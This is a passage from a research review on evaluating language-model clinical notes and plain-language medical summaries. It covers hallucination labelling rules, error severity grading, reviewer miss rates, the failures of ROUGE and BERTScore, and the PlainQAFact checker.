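Labelers must also decide how to treat a conclusion that seems to follow from the source but isn't stated in it. Many studies label all such conclusions as hallucinations. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) gives an example from calls about heart-attack patients. One patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the summary added a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion due to liver failure. The raters labeled the diagnosis a hallucination because neither doctor had stated it, although nobody reported it as inaccurate.

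*Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025) applies the same rule to short clues that a model extracted from interview notes. Some clues mentioned disturbed sleep in patients with depression whose notes did not mention it. Disturbed sleep is common in depression, but a particular patient may not have it. By this rule, 30.2% of clues from Korean notes were hallucinations, compared with 13.4% of clues from English translations of the same notes.

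*Beyond Literal Summarization*, the vendor study from April 2026, argues that the strict rule penalizes good notes because interpretation is part of a clinician's work. It sorts statements into five tiers:

1. Direct statements from the conversation.
2. Paraphrases, including another name for the same drug.
3. Reasonable clinical inferences.
4. Speculation with no basis in the conversation.
5. Contradictions of the conversation.

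Only the last two tiers count as hallucinations. To test the effect, the researchers generated notes for 100 consultations and had a language-model judge mark everything that nobody had directly said. By that standard, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. A second judge, which followed the five tiers, found a rate of 9.1%, and human annotators found 10.4%.

The comparison overstates the importance of inference. The strict judge rejected "emesis" where the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" where the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Few supporters of a strict rule would call these hallucinations. The second judge also searched every section of the note for support and consulted medical dictionaries, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from accepting inferences. Similar averages also don't show that the judge and the annotators objected to the same statements.

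The study's own example shows how a looser rule can excuse real errors. A patient who takes ibuprofen every day describes burning stomach pain, and the doctor presses on his abdomen and orders tests. The second judge accepted these statements from the note, among others:

- "Alert, in no acute distress." The judge's reason was that the patient had normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.
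- A peptic ulcer due to ibuprofen. The doctor never named a diagnosis, and Asgari and colleagues would probably class this as a causality hallucination.
- A possible referral to a specialist if symptoms persist. The doctor never mentioned one. In the emergency summaries, invented follow-up appointments were the second most common kind of hallucination.

The note also lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking). The patient said he smoked for about 15 years but not how much. The researchers say the looser judge still catches real fabrications, and they give two examples from this case, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the note they print, so the case is weak evidence that the safeguard works.

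The strict rule can be pedantic, but a reader of the note will assume that the doctor made the diagnosis, even if the doctor was still undecided. The distinction can also matter legally. In Australia, Fox and colleagues explain, a scribe that only transcribes conversations is not regulated as a medical device, but one that produces a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state is. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by reporting inferences and fabrications separately, so that readers could apply whichever rule they prefer.

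### How serious an error is

The studies also differ on which errors do more harm. Asgari and colleagues rated hallucinations as major more often than omissions. In the study of emergency summaries, one physician scored the potential harm of every error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. The averages are low because most errors scored near zero.

Written criteria seem to make such ratings more consistent. In their companion paper on language-model judges, Fox and colleagues grade a fact as *critical* if losing it could plausibly change treatment or safety, *supporting* if the loss weakens the record without changing what happens next, and *peripheral* if it has no plausible consequence. In the wrist note, the penicillin reaction would be critical and "with food" probably supporting. These criteria probably account for much of the rise in agreement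 between models from a kappa of 0.177 to 0.662. Their exact contribution can't be determined because the lower figure comes from two generations of one model family grading 171 details and the higher from two different families grading 683.

Agreement between models doesn't show that clinicians would agree with them, so two clinicians graded 32 errors from the scribe audit using the same criteria. They matched the existing grade in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away. This is limited support for the grades, because the audit had graded 77% of its findings critical, and a clinician who called everything critical would have matched about as often. When the clinicians disagreed with the audit, the one who was an author of the study always chose a higher grade, and the one who had no part in the study always chose a lower grade.

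A test on 20 facts spread across all three grades is more informative. The physician author gave 14 of them the same grade as the models did (weighted kappa 0.63), but agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades. The overall agreement is reasonable for someone who wrote the criteria, but it leaves doubt about the top grade, which matters most to any system that ranks omissions automatically.

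### What reviewers overlook

All these rates depend on people noticing errors, and people miss many of them. In the planted-error experiment mentioned earlier, by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. If two labelers working independently each caught a third, together they would still miss 44%. Labelers who check every sentence against its source should do better, but the figure still supports the advice of Khoruzhaya and colleagues that at least two independent experts should review each summary.

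Errors also survive review in working clinics. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians examined 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians on diagnosis and treatment. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations were still in the final record. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), 44% of British family doctors who use AI scribes said they find errors in 10–30% of their documentation, but surveys like this can't count the errors that users miss.

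Clinicians identify more errors when someone points out possible ones. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians reading without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. When Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 46 proposed errors, the clinicians judged 45 to be genuine. Either nearly all the errors were real, or people tend to agree when asked to confirm a problem. But in another study, where ten clinicians judged flagged errors, their agreement with one another was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

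Errors that labelers miss also distort the evaluation of detectors, because a program that correctly flags one is marked as raising a false alarm. Most of the flags from Suki's misplacement checker matched nothing that clinicians had marked, but some of those flags may have been correct. To find out, a reviewer would have to check each unmatched flag against the source, preferably with unflagged passages mixed in so that the reviewer can't simply agree with the program.

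## Comparing generated text with a reference text

Researchers usually score a generated note by using software to measure how closely it resembles a clinician's reference note for the same consultation. The score's usefulness depends on the similarity measure and the quality of the reference note.

### Counting shared words

One of the most common scores is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) to compare automatic summaries with summaries that people had written. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that two texts share and ignores their order. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives the formulas:

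$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the generated text}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Words that appear only in the generated text lower precision, and words that appear only in the reference lower recall. The combined score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

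Suppose the reference is "No fever. Possible sprain of the right wrist.", which has eight words.

| Generated text | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No fever. Possible sprain of the left wrist. | 7 | 0.875 |
| Possible sprain of the right wrist. | 6 | 0.857 |
| Temperature normal. The right wrist may be sprained. | 3 | 0.375 |

The note with the wrong wrist scores highest, the note that omits the absence of fever scores almost as high, and the faithful paraphrase scores less than half as much as either. Some versions of ROUGE reduce words to their stems before counting, so that "sprained" matches "sprain", but that would raise the paraphrase's score only to 0.5. "Temperature normal", like "afebrile", shares no words with "No fever", but even with "No fever" put back, the paraphrase scores only 0.625, well below the note that names the wrong wrist.

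Counting longer units doesn't solve the problem. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words and gives the text with the wrong wrist 0.71 and the paraphrase 0.29. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and its scores here are the same as those of ROUGE-1. BLEU, a score from machine translation, also counts shared word sequences and has the same weakness.

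Real notes are longer, which makes single-word errors even harder to detect. If someone replaces one word in a copy of the reference, ROUGE-1 falls by one divided by the number of words. That is 0.125 in the eight-word note but 0.002 in a 500-word note, although an error about the patient's wrist is equally serious in both.

### Comparing embeddings and medical concepts

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the word as used in that sentence. The software then compares every word of the generated text $G$ with every word of the reference $R$. Its measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Finally, it keeps the best match for each word and averages these matches in both directions:

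$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{r \in R}\cos\big(f(g), f(r)\big) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\max_{g \in G}\cos\big(f(r), f(g)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the embedding of a word, and $|G|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of words in $G$ and $R$. BERTScore combines precision and recall the same way ROUGE-1 does.

Under this method "sprained" is a close match for "sprain", which is an improvement, but "left" is also a close match for "right", because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentences. The method can also miss a dropped negation. If a note omits the "no" from "no fever", the "no" in the reference can still match the one in "no cough".

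BERTScores also bunch together near the top of the scale. Palau and colleagues had several models describe scans of the lower spine. MAIRA-2, a radiology model poorly suited to this kind of scan, began one report by describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Its reports had an average BERTScore of 89.7 out of 100, compared with 91.1 for those by ChatGPT-5.0, which did describe the discs. Even the models with the best scores did little better than chance when asked which discs were abnormal.

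A third approach compares medical concepts. Software extracts the conditions, body parts, drugs and other clinical terms from each text, usually with a medical dictionary that treats "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as the same concept. It then applies the ROUGE-1 formula to the two lists of concepts instead of to the words in the texts. MedCon is one such score. F1-RadGraph, designed for radiology, also extracts the relations between concepts.

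How well this works depends on what the software records about each concept. A simple program would list fever, sprain and wrist for the reference above. It would find the same three concepts in the note about the left wrist and in "Fever. Possible sprain of the right wrist.", so both would score a perfect 1. The faithful paraphrase might score only 0.67 if the program treated "temperature" and "fever" as different concepts.

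### Tests on altered text

Several research teams have altered texts in known ways to see how the scores change. In *AgentsEval*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 chest CT reports to varying degrees. Some rewrites were paraphrases that preserved the facts, while others changed the facts but kept much of the wording. In the findings sections, the heaviest paraphrases averaged 49.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 89.2 on BERTScore. Rewrites that contradicted about 90% of the statements scored higher on both, averaging 64.7 and 92.2.

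In one example, the original report described lymph nodes under 1 cm and a heart of normal size. A false version with nodes over 1 cm and an enlarged heart scored 0.89 on ROUGE-1, while a faithful paraphrase scored 0.53. Reports on eye scans showed the same pattern. The short "impression" sections of the CT reports, where radiologists give their conclusions, were a partial exception, because the most contradictory rewrites scored somewhat below the heaviest paraphrases.

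These rewrites deliberately set wording against meaning, so they show how badly the scores can fail rather than how often they do. Fu and colleagues also tested the scores on two collections of reports in which physicians had marked the errors. BERTScore tracked the number and severity of errors fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for ROUGE-1. Reports with many errors probably also differ more from the reference in wording, which a similarity score can detect. Such a score may help rank a batch of reports, but it won't reveal a single wrong word in an otherwise good one.

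Palau and colleagues found that BERTScore fell by 6.6% when they paraphrased spine reports, by 6.6% when they reversed negations and by 5.3% when they moved findings to a different disc. Superficial changes to the structure, such as adding a standard header, lowered it by 11.5%. The researchers conclude that stylistic changes lower BERTScore more than diagnostic errors do. That holds for structure, but paraphrasing and reversing negations had the same effect, so a drop of 6.6% could mean either a harmless rewrite or the opposite diagnosis. The edits also changed different numbers of words, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of meaning.

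*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scores on chest CT reports and found that BERTScore responded much less to errors. It fell by only about 0.02 even after a language model had inserted multiple errors into each report, mainly left-right mix-ups and reversed negations. F1-RadGraph fell by 0.40 for the same errors, but harmless rephrasing changed it by between −42% and +69%, depending on the system that wrote the reports. Nobody independently checked that the language model had made the intended edits, so the exact figures are uncertain. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also finds that BERTScore reacts too weakly to clinically serious errors, though it rates the score as fairly resistant to superficial changes.

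Gupta and colleagues provide the evidence closest to everyday clinical notes. To build their test set, ACI-Defect, they took 40 clinician-written notes from ACI-Bench and inserted one defect at a time, using eleven kinds that reflect clinicians' complaints about generated notes. They then scored each altered note against its original. Their measure of concept overlap was a simplified version of MedCon. The table shows how far the scores fell from a perfect 1 for six of the defects and for a control in which the researchers deleted words at random.

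| Change to the note | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Concept overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from the assessment and plan moved into the history | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Invented normal examination finding | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Detail such as a dose or side of the body deleted | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Current problem relabeled "History of" | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Patient's sex changed | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
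| Reason for the visit rewritten as a full sentence | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Control: 15% of words deleted at random | 0.081 | – | 0.125 |

No defect lowered any of the three scores by more than 0.037. Rewriting the reason for the visit as a full sentence lowered ROUGE-1 the most. Clinicians may find the full sentence wordy, but it changes no facts. Inventing an examination finding lowered ROUGE-1 about half as much. Moving a sentence did not change the score, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order.

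The control shows that the scores can change, and the size of the change follows from the ROUGE-1 formula. A note with 15% of its words missing has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.85, so its F1 score is 0.919, a drop of 0.081. The drop would be the same whichever words were missing. Language-model judges that answered a narrow question about each kind of defect did far better, finding a median of 95% of the planted examples.

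Even a small drop in score revealed the edit in this test, because each altered note was otherwise identical to its reference. A generated note, however, differs from its reference nearly everywhere. Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, scored one model's notes against the ACI-Bench references and got an average ROUGE-1 of 0.171 ± 0.016. A change of 0.004 for the wrong sex would be too small to detect within that uncertainty.

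### Why one study found that word overlap resists rephrasing

Arias-Duart and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict these tests. They had a language model rephrase other models' answers to health questions several times, then scored every version. ROUGE scores varied least, BERTScore varied much more, and scores from Prometheus, a language model that grades answers, varied most. They conclude that most word-overlap scores change little when text is rephrased, perhaps because key medical terms stay the same.

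The disagreement is mostly about what the studies measured. Arias-Duart and colleagues measured how much the scores of different rephrasings varied among themselves. Fu and colleagues measured how far a paraphrase fell below a perfect match. A score can pass one test and fail the other, as the wrist example shows:

- "Temperature normal. The right wrist may be sprained."
- "The right wrist could be sprained. Normal temperature."
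- "The right wrist is perhaps sprained. Temperature normal."

Each of the three versions shares three of its eight words with the reference, so they all get the same score, 0.375, which is far too low.

Sharma and colleagues also rephrased generated text, which makes their study more comparable, but they reported percentage changes. Four general-purpose scores, including ROUGE and BERTScore, fell by between 1% and 49%. A large percentage change in a low score can be tiny in absolute terms. For example, a BLEU score that falls from 0.02 to 0.01 has halved, but the change adds almost nothing to a measure of variance.

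Arias-Duart and colleagues' ranking of scores is also questionable because they divided each variance by the range of the score. Variance is in squared units, so this doesn't make scores with different scales comparable. The choice of judge probably matters too. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that punctuation and formatting affected Prometheus's scores. By contrast, the scoring method that Fu and colleagues built on DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than Prometheus, gave light and heavy paraphrases of CT findings nearly the same score, 97.0 and 96.5 out of 100.

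More importantly, Arias-Duart and colleagues didn't add any errors in this experiment, so it can't show that the steadier scores were more accurate. A score that gave every text 0.5 would have been perfectly steady. Sharma and colleagues found that CRG, which checks whether a report mentions each finding on a fixed list, was among the scores least affected by rephrasing. But when clinical experts rated 175 reports on which the eight scores disagreed most, CRG correlated negatively with their ratings.

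### Problems with the reference notes

Even a better comparison method would depend on the quality of the reference. Gupta and colleagues point out that clinicians who document the same consultation write materially different but equally acceptable notes. For example, one clinician might list every symptom the patient denied, while another lists only those relevant to the diagnosis. Lin designed ROUGE to compare a summary with multiple "ideal" summaries, but researchers usually compare a generated clinical note with only one reference.

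A generated note can score lower for including a true fact that the clinician left out of the reference. The eight-word reference doesn't mention the patient's reaction to penicillin. If a generated note repeats the reference word for word and adds "Rash after penicillin in childhood.", its ROUGE-1 score falls from 1 to 0.762, a larger drop than for naming the wrong wrist.

Two audits suggest that such gaps are normal. Fox and colleagues found material discrepancies in all 98 reference notes they audited. Of these notes, 53 came from PriMock57, a collection of British primary-care consultations with actors as patients, and 45 came from ACI-Bench. A language model first listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and further model checks tested the list. A model then compared the clinician's note with the transcript and the list, and was instructed not to penalize valid paraphrases.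 It classed a discrepancy as material if it could affect how someone understands or manages the patient's case.

The finding that every note was faulty depends on a single model applying a strict standard. PriMock57 notes are also brief by design, which inflates the number of missing facts. The lists of facts may also have been too demanding. For a set of invented consultations, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors considered necessary, but it initially listed about 42 facts per consultation, compared with the authors' 24. The researchers later filtered out less important facts, which narrowed the gap.

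Even so, missing facts account for only 495 of the 886 material discrepancies. The other 391, about four per note, are errors, unsupported statements and uncertain findings stated as definite. These are reason to distrust the references even if the missing facts are not counted.

Gupta and colleagues relied more on people. Three clinicians divided 40 ACI-Bench notes among them and checked 1,878 sentences for hallucinations. They also checked whether the notes had wrongly left out any of 2,062 facts that a language model had extracted from the transcripts. The clinicians worked without seeing the verdicts of the researchers' language-model judges, and an adjudicator then reviewed every disagreement between a clinician and a judge. By the final labels, 32 of the 40 notes contained hallucinations and all 40 had omissions. Hallucinations appeared in 5.4% of sentences, and 17.8% of the facts were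 wrongly missing or incomplete.

The adjudicator could see which label came from the judge. This matters most for hallucinations, because adjudication more than doubled the number of hallucinated sentences, from 44 to 102, but raised the number of omissions only from 334 to 368. The omission result is therefore more reliable. Clinicians also agreed more about omissions. When a second clinician relabeled ten of the notes, Cohen's kappa with the original labels was 0.61 for omissions and 0.41 for hallucinations. However, the second clinician marked more defects than the first, so the original labels may have been too lenient.

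The teams took different approaches to correcting the reference notes. Fox and colleagues had a model repair them, which took an average of 18.7 edits per note in PriMock57 and 15.7 in ACI-Bench. After further fixes, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest checks. Gupta and colleagues published corrected labels but left the notes alone, because automatic repairs would make the reference a product of the system under evaluation. That objection is strongest when the repaired note serves as a model answer. Ideal wording matters less for Fox and colleagues, who used the repaired notes as clean texts in which to plant known errors.

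### What reference comparison can still do

Software checks a generated text against a reference better when it compares their meaning instead of their surface similarity. GREEN, one of the scores that Sharma and colleagues tested, uses a language model trained to find errors in radiology reports. Its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with expert ratings on the 175 disputed reports, compared with 0.26–0.35 for the general-purpose scores. In AgentsEval, a language model lists the important findings in the reference, looks up each one in the generated report, and scores whether the two agree. AgentsEval gave the most heavily paraphrased CT findings 96.5 out of 100 and the most contradictory rewrites 10.6.

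Prompting one model to rate how similar the generated and reference texts are in meaning tracked physicians' error labels almost as well as AgentsEval did, so AgentsEval's more elaborate procedure may not be necessary. These methods can't correct a faulty reference. AgentsEval also draws its list of findings mainly from reference reports, so it may miss an invented finding that isn't on the list.

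ROUGE and BERTScore are still useful for comparing versions of one system. A developer who changes a prompt can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred consultations and compare the average scores. Both versions are scored against the same faulty references, so some of the faults cancel out. A sudden drop may mean that the new version cuts notes short or skips a section. Very low scores can also show that a system has broken down. In the spine study, a larger version of BiomedGPT averaged 22 on BERTScore with one type of scan, while the smaller version averaged 89.

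A change in the score doesn't show whether the notes have become more or less accurate, so the developer still has to read them. A new house style can lower the score without making the notes any less accurate, and a new version may raise it just by sounding more like the reference. Using several scores helps less than it seems to, because Arias-Duart and colleagues found that word-overlap scores and BERTScore correlate strongly with one another. A rise in all of them is therefore only slightly better evidence of improvement than a rise in one.

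## Checking text rewritten from expert into lay language

The plain-language version of a doctor's letter should use different words from the original, because the patient may not understand the original. This causes three problems for software that checks one against the other. The examples in the table are invented.

| Problem | Doctor's text | Patient's version | Likely verdict of a simple checker |
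|---|---|---|---|
| Different words for one thing | Myocardial infarction in 2019. | You had a heart attack in 2019. | Unsupported, although the translation is correct |
| One word with two meanings | Lymph nodes positive. | Your lymph nodes are positive. | Correct, although some patients will take it as good news |
| Explanation missing from the source | Take ibuprofen. | Take ibuprofen, a medicine that eases pain and swelling. | Hallucination, although the explanation is true |

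### Different words for one thing

Word matching can't link "myocardial infarction" to "heart attack". A medical dictionary can, but it helps less when the writer chooses a broader term. For example, "lab test" is often a good plain-language replacement for "nucleic acid amplification test", even though the two don't mean the same thing.

Comparing the text with human-written versions doesn't solve the problem, even when there are several. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. In its first year, each of the 400 test abstracts had four human-written adaptations, but word-overlap scores still correlated poorly with expert ratings of simplicity and accuracy. For example, one system scored 53 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, and 95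 for accuracy, while another scored 60 on ROUGE-1 and 75 for accuracy. SARI and SAMSA, two scores designed for simplified text, did worst, while BERTScore did much better.

Researchers still use these scores. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026) reports ROUGE, BERTScore and SARI, but also includes a check against the source and ratings of accuracy and completeness.

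Language models can match many expert terms with their lay equivalents, which makes this the easiest of the three problems. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) had five models write plain-language summaries of medical reviews and used GPT-5.2 to check them. When the models had no information about the reader, their simplified statements scored 0.92–0.98 out of 1 for how well the abstract supported them. GPT-5.2 may have been too lenient, but it clearly didn't treat every change of wording as an error.

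### Familiar words with a medical meaning

"Positive" and "impressive" are usually good in everyday English, but in medicine positive lymph nodes contain cancer, and an impressive X-ray generally means bad news. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (2022), Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair about phrases like these.

| Phrase | Intended meaning | Share who understood |
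|---|---|---|
| Negative cancer screening test | No cancer found | 96% |
| Unremarkable chest X-ray | Good news | 80% |
| Your tumor is progressing | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| Your nodes are positive | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| Neuro exam is grossly intact | Good news | 41% |
| Impressive X-ray findings | Bad news | 21% |
| Occult infection | Hidden infection | 2% |

In a survey covering 13 phrases, more respondents thought an "occult infection" had something to do with a curse than knew what it meant. About 65% of the respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the US population, so the general public may do worse. However, education made a significant difference for only two of the phrases.

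Readers don't always know that they have misunderstood, so their confidence is not enough to rely on. Dissanayake, Moss and colleagues interviewed 15 people as they read mock reports on tissue samples (*Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, 2025). Participants accurately explained only 48% of the terms they were confident they knew. One guessed that the "histo" in "immunohistochemical" had to do with antihistamines, when it refers to tissue. The sample was small, and Gotlieb and colleagues found that people who felt more confident were generally more likely to be right.

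Some readers notice that a "negative" result could mean good or bad news. In *Patient Recommendations for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns*, a study of online genetic test results, one patient asked of a negative result, "Is that thumbs up or thumbs down?" Software that simplifies text by replacing rare words wouldn't help this patient, because "negative" is a common word.

A checker that compares a lay rewrite with the original will pass any copied phrase, so the least helpful rewrite can look the most faithful. In *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), three models summarized 115 abstracts of clinical trials for lay readers. Two senior medical students rated Alpaca's summaries the most accurate, but Alpaca had copied much of the original wording. By a standard readability formula, its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts, while GPT-4's were almost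 three school grades easier.

Finding these misunderstandings requires testing what readers conclude from the text, not just asking whether they find it clear. In the study by Chan and colleagues, the 50 lay participants rated summaries on nine qualities, including simplicity and how well the text matched their knowledge. Their ratings had almost no correlation with their scores on comprehension questions.

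Clearer wording helps readers but can make the text harder to check against its source. Gotlieb and colleagues found that 87% of people understood "your blood culture was negative", while about 97% understood a sentence saying that they did not have an infection in their blood. The second version would be harder to verify with a word-matching checker. A strict clinician might also object that it overstates the test result, because a blood culture can miss an infection.

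### Explanations that the source doesn't contain

Writers of plain-language texts often add definitions, background and examples, which researchers call *elaborative explanations*. In one FactPICO summary, GPT-4 explained whiplash as "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". This explanation wasn't in the abstract, but it is accurate and useful.

Other additions were misleading. After summarizing a trial of knee injections for arthritis, GPT-4 suggested that morphine could help "granny or grandpa", which the medical student reviewing it called bad advice. Llama-2 summarized a study of whether raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats and presented the benefit as an established fact. A checker that flags every addition would catch both errors, but it would also flag the whiplash explanation.

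False additions were common with these older models, appearing in 31% of GPT-4's summaries and 38% of Llama-2's. The FactPICO article also describes the 31% figure as a share of all additions, but it matches 36 of the 115 summaries exactly.

Human writers also add a lot of material. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) introduces PlainFact, a data set built from 200 plain-language summaries, mainly of reviews published by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. Annotators with biomedical degrees compared all 2,740 sentences with the scientific abstracts. They classed 44% of the sentences as elaborative explanations and the rest as simplifications of the abstract. About 66% of the explanations, or 796 sentences, could not be directly verified in the abstract. A checker that used only the abstract could therefore flag 29% of all the sentences as unsupported, even if every one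 were true.

Of these 1,213 explanatory sentences, 533 provided background and 512 described methods or results, while only 82 defined a term and 10 gave an example. The source needed to check a sentence depends on what it explains. A textbook can confirm what a bronchodilator is, but it may not describe how a particular review selected its studies, so the checker needs the full review for that.

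The annotators often disagreed about which sentences were explanations (Cohen's kappa was only 0.43). Sometimes one of them had missed support in the abstract, and sometimes they disagreed about whether a sentence added anything. FactPICO's annotators reached 0.65 on a similar question, but with a version of kappa that tends to give higher scores. They agreed more about whether an addition was correct, at 0.86, although this covers only the 48 additions that both marked. It may therefore be easier to judge whether an explanation is correct than whether it adds new information.

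### How PlainQAFact checks a summary

You and Guo used these labels to develop PlainQAFact, a checker that treats explanations differently from simplifications. Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Ibuprofen eases pain and swelling." The program works as follows:

1. **Classify the sentence.** A small language model trained on PlainFact decides whether each sentence is a simplification or an explanation. It should class this one as an explanation if the abstract doesn't say what ibuprofen does.
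2. **Retrieve medical knowledge.** For an explanation, the program searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, and adds the passages it finds to the abstract. For a simplification, it uses only the abstract.
3. **Generate questions.** One model picks out a key phrase, such as "swelling", and another writes a question with that phrase as the answer: "Ibuprofen eases pain and what?" A filter removes questions that the summary itself can't answer.
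4. **Answer the questions.** Another model looks for the answer in the abstract and any retrieved passages. It might find "inflammation".
5. **Compare the answers.** BERTScore measures how similar "swelling" and "inflammation" are. A low score suggests that the evidence doesn't support the sentence.

The score for the whole summary is a weighted average:

$$\text{PlainQAFact} = \frac{\bar{s}\,n_s + \bar{e}\,n_e}{n_s + n_e}$$

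Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the simplifications and $n_s$ is their number, while $\bar{e}$ and $n_e$ are the same quantities for the explanations. If six simplifications average 0.8 and four explanations average 0.5, the summary scores (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.68.

Averaging sentence scores makes a single error hard to see. Summaries in PlainFact have about 14 sentences each, so if an error lowers one sentence's score from 0.8 to 0.2, the summary's score falls by only about 0.04. The individual sentence scores are more useful for finding specific mistakes.

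### Results on planted and real errors

To test the program, You and Guo needed false summaries. An earlier test set, APPLS (2024), contains human-written summaries altered by rule. According to You and Guo, it showed that existing checkers had trouble with errors in added explanations, but its rules could produce incoherent or implausible text. They instead had GPT-4o rewrite every sentence of each PlainFact summary into a false one. They did the same with 200 summaries from CELLS, the larger collection from which PlainFact comes.

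A third data set, FareBio, contains summaries that seven language models wrote of 25 full scientific articles, including errors the models made on their own. The table shows the AUC for PlainQAFact and three alternatives. Like PlainQAFact, QAFactEval generates and answers questions, but it uses only the source.

| Method | PlainFact | PlainFact, explanations only | CELLS | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
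| PlainQAFact | 0.964 | 0.833 | 0.938 | 0.661 |
| QAFactEval | 0.964 | 0.793 | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.992 | 0.887 | 0.993 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 0.853 | 0.670 | 0.834 | 0.830 |

The high scores on PlainFact and CELLS come from an easy test, because every sentence in a false summary is wrong. A checker can detect a false summary even if it cannot assess the explanations. This is probably why QAFactEval did as well as PlainQAFact on complete summaries. PlainQAFact did better on explanations alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

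Retrieval seems to help when the source doesn't contain the information needed to check a sentence. For sentences that the program classed as explanations, adding textbooks and StatPearls to the abstract raised the AUC from 0.727 to 0.810. For complete summaries, it rose only from 0.943 to 0.964. Retrieving passages for every sentence lowered it to 0.932, perhaps because irrelevant passages led the program to wrong answers.

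GPT-4o did best on the planted errors, but it had also written them and may have recognized its own style. Its results also varied much more from run to run. In another test on CELLS, You and Guo replaced medical terms with related but incorrect ones instead of asking GPT-4o to write errors. PlainQAFact still outperformed the other automatic scores, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's writing.

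On FareBio, which is closer to real use, PlainQAFact's result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. QuestEval, an older question-answering score that had done poorly on the other sets, did best, with an AUC of 0.864. But FareBio yielded only 33 false summaries, and some of its labels are wrong, including one that marks a correct restatement of the source as false, so its results can't establish which checker is best.

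One FareBio summary cut a range of results short, leaving a false value of 0. PlainQAFact generated a question about whose performance the sentence described, found the matching answer "physicians", and never checked the number. This is a serious weakness for medical text, where a wrong number can lead to a wrong dose. In PlainFact, PlainQAFact gave a low score to a true description of a contraceptive patch because it had retrieved a passage about dressings for skin grafts.

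The PlainFact data also rest on the assumption that authors' own plain-language summaries are correct, and You and Guo acknowledge that this may not always be true. Expert raters checked four sets of human rewrites for the PLABA competition and scored them between 93 and 99 out of 100 for faithfulness to the source. Those writers hadn't written the original papers, but even careful human rewrites seem to contain some errors, so PlainFact may too.

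Chan and colleagues also separated simplifications from explanations in 2026, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. It checked simplifications against the abstract and explanations against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. In summaries written without information about the reader, explanations scored 0.60–0.67, far below the simplifications. The unconfirmed explanations weren't necessarily false, because the five passages may not include the necessary evidence. A tool that flagged all of them would therefore give a human reviewer a lot of harmless text to check.

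### What simplification leaves out

Simplification also removes information or makes it vague. For *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of clinical trials. Annotators with linguistic training compared the simplified versions with the originals, imagining a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial. They wrote 1,000 questions about information that had disappeared or become unclear, with answers from the original abstracts.

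Only 26% of the questions concerned information that was completely missing. The other 74% concerned details that GPT-4 had oversimplified. One abstract reported that arm exercise combined with electrical stimulation of the lower limbs improved "brachial artery endothelial function", which the researchers measured by how far the main artery of the arm widened. The simplified version said that it improved "arm function", which a reader could easily take to mean stronger arms. A check only for whether the summary mentions the result would miss this distortion.

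About 42% of the questions concerned the methods sections of the abstracts, and only 3.5% concerned the conclusions. Omitting technical details of the methods may be acceptable, but these sections also describe who took part and what treatment they received, which can determine whether a result applies to a patient.

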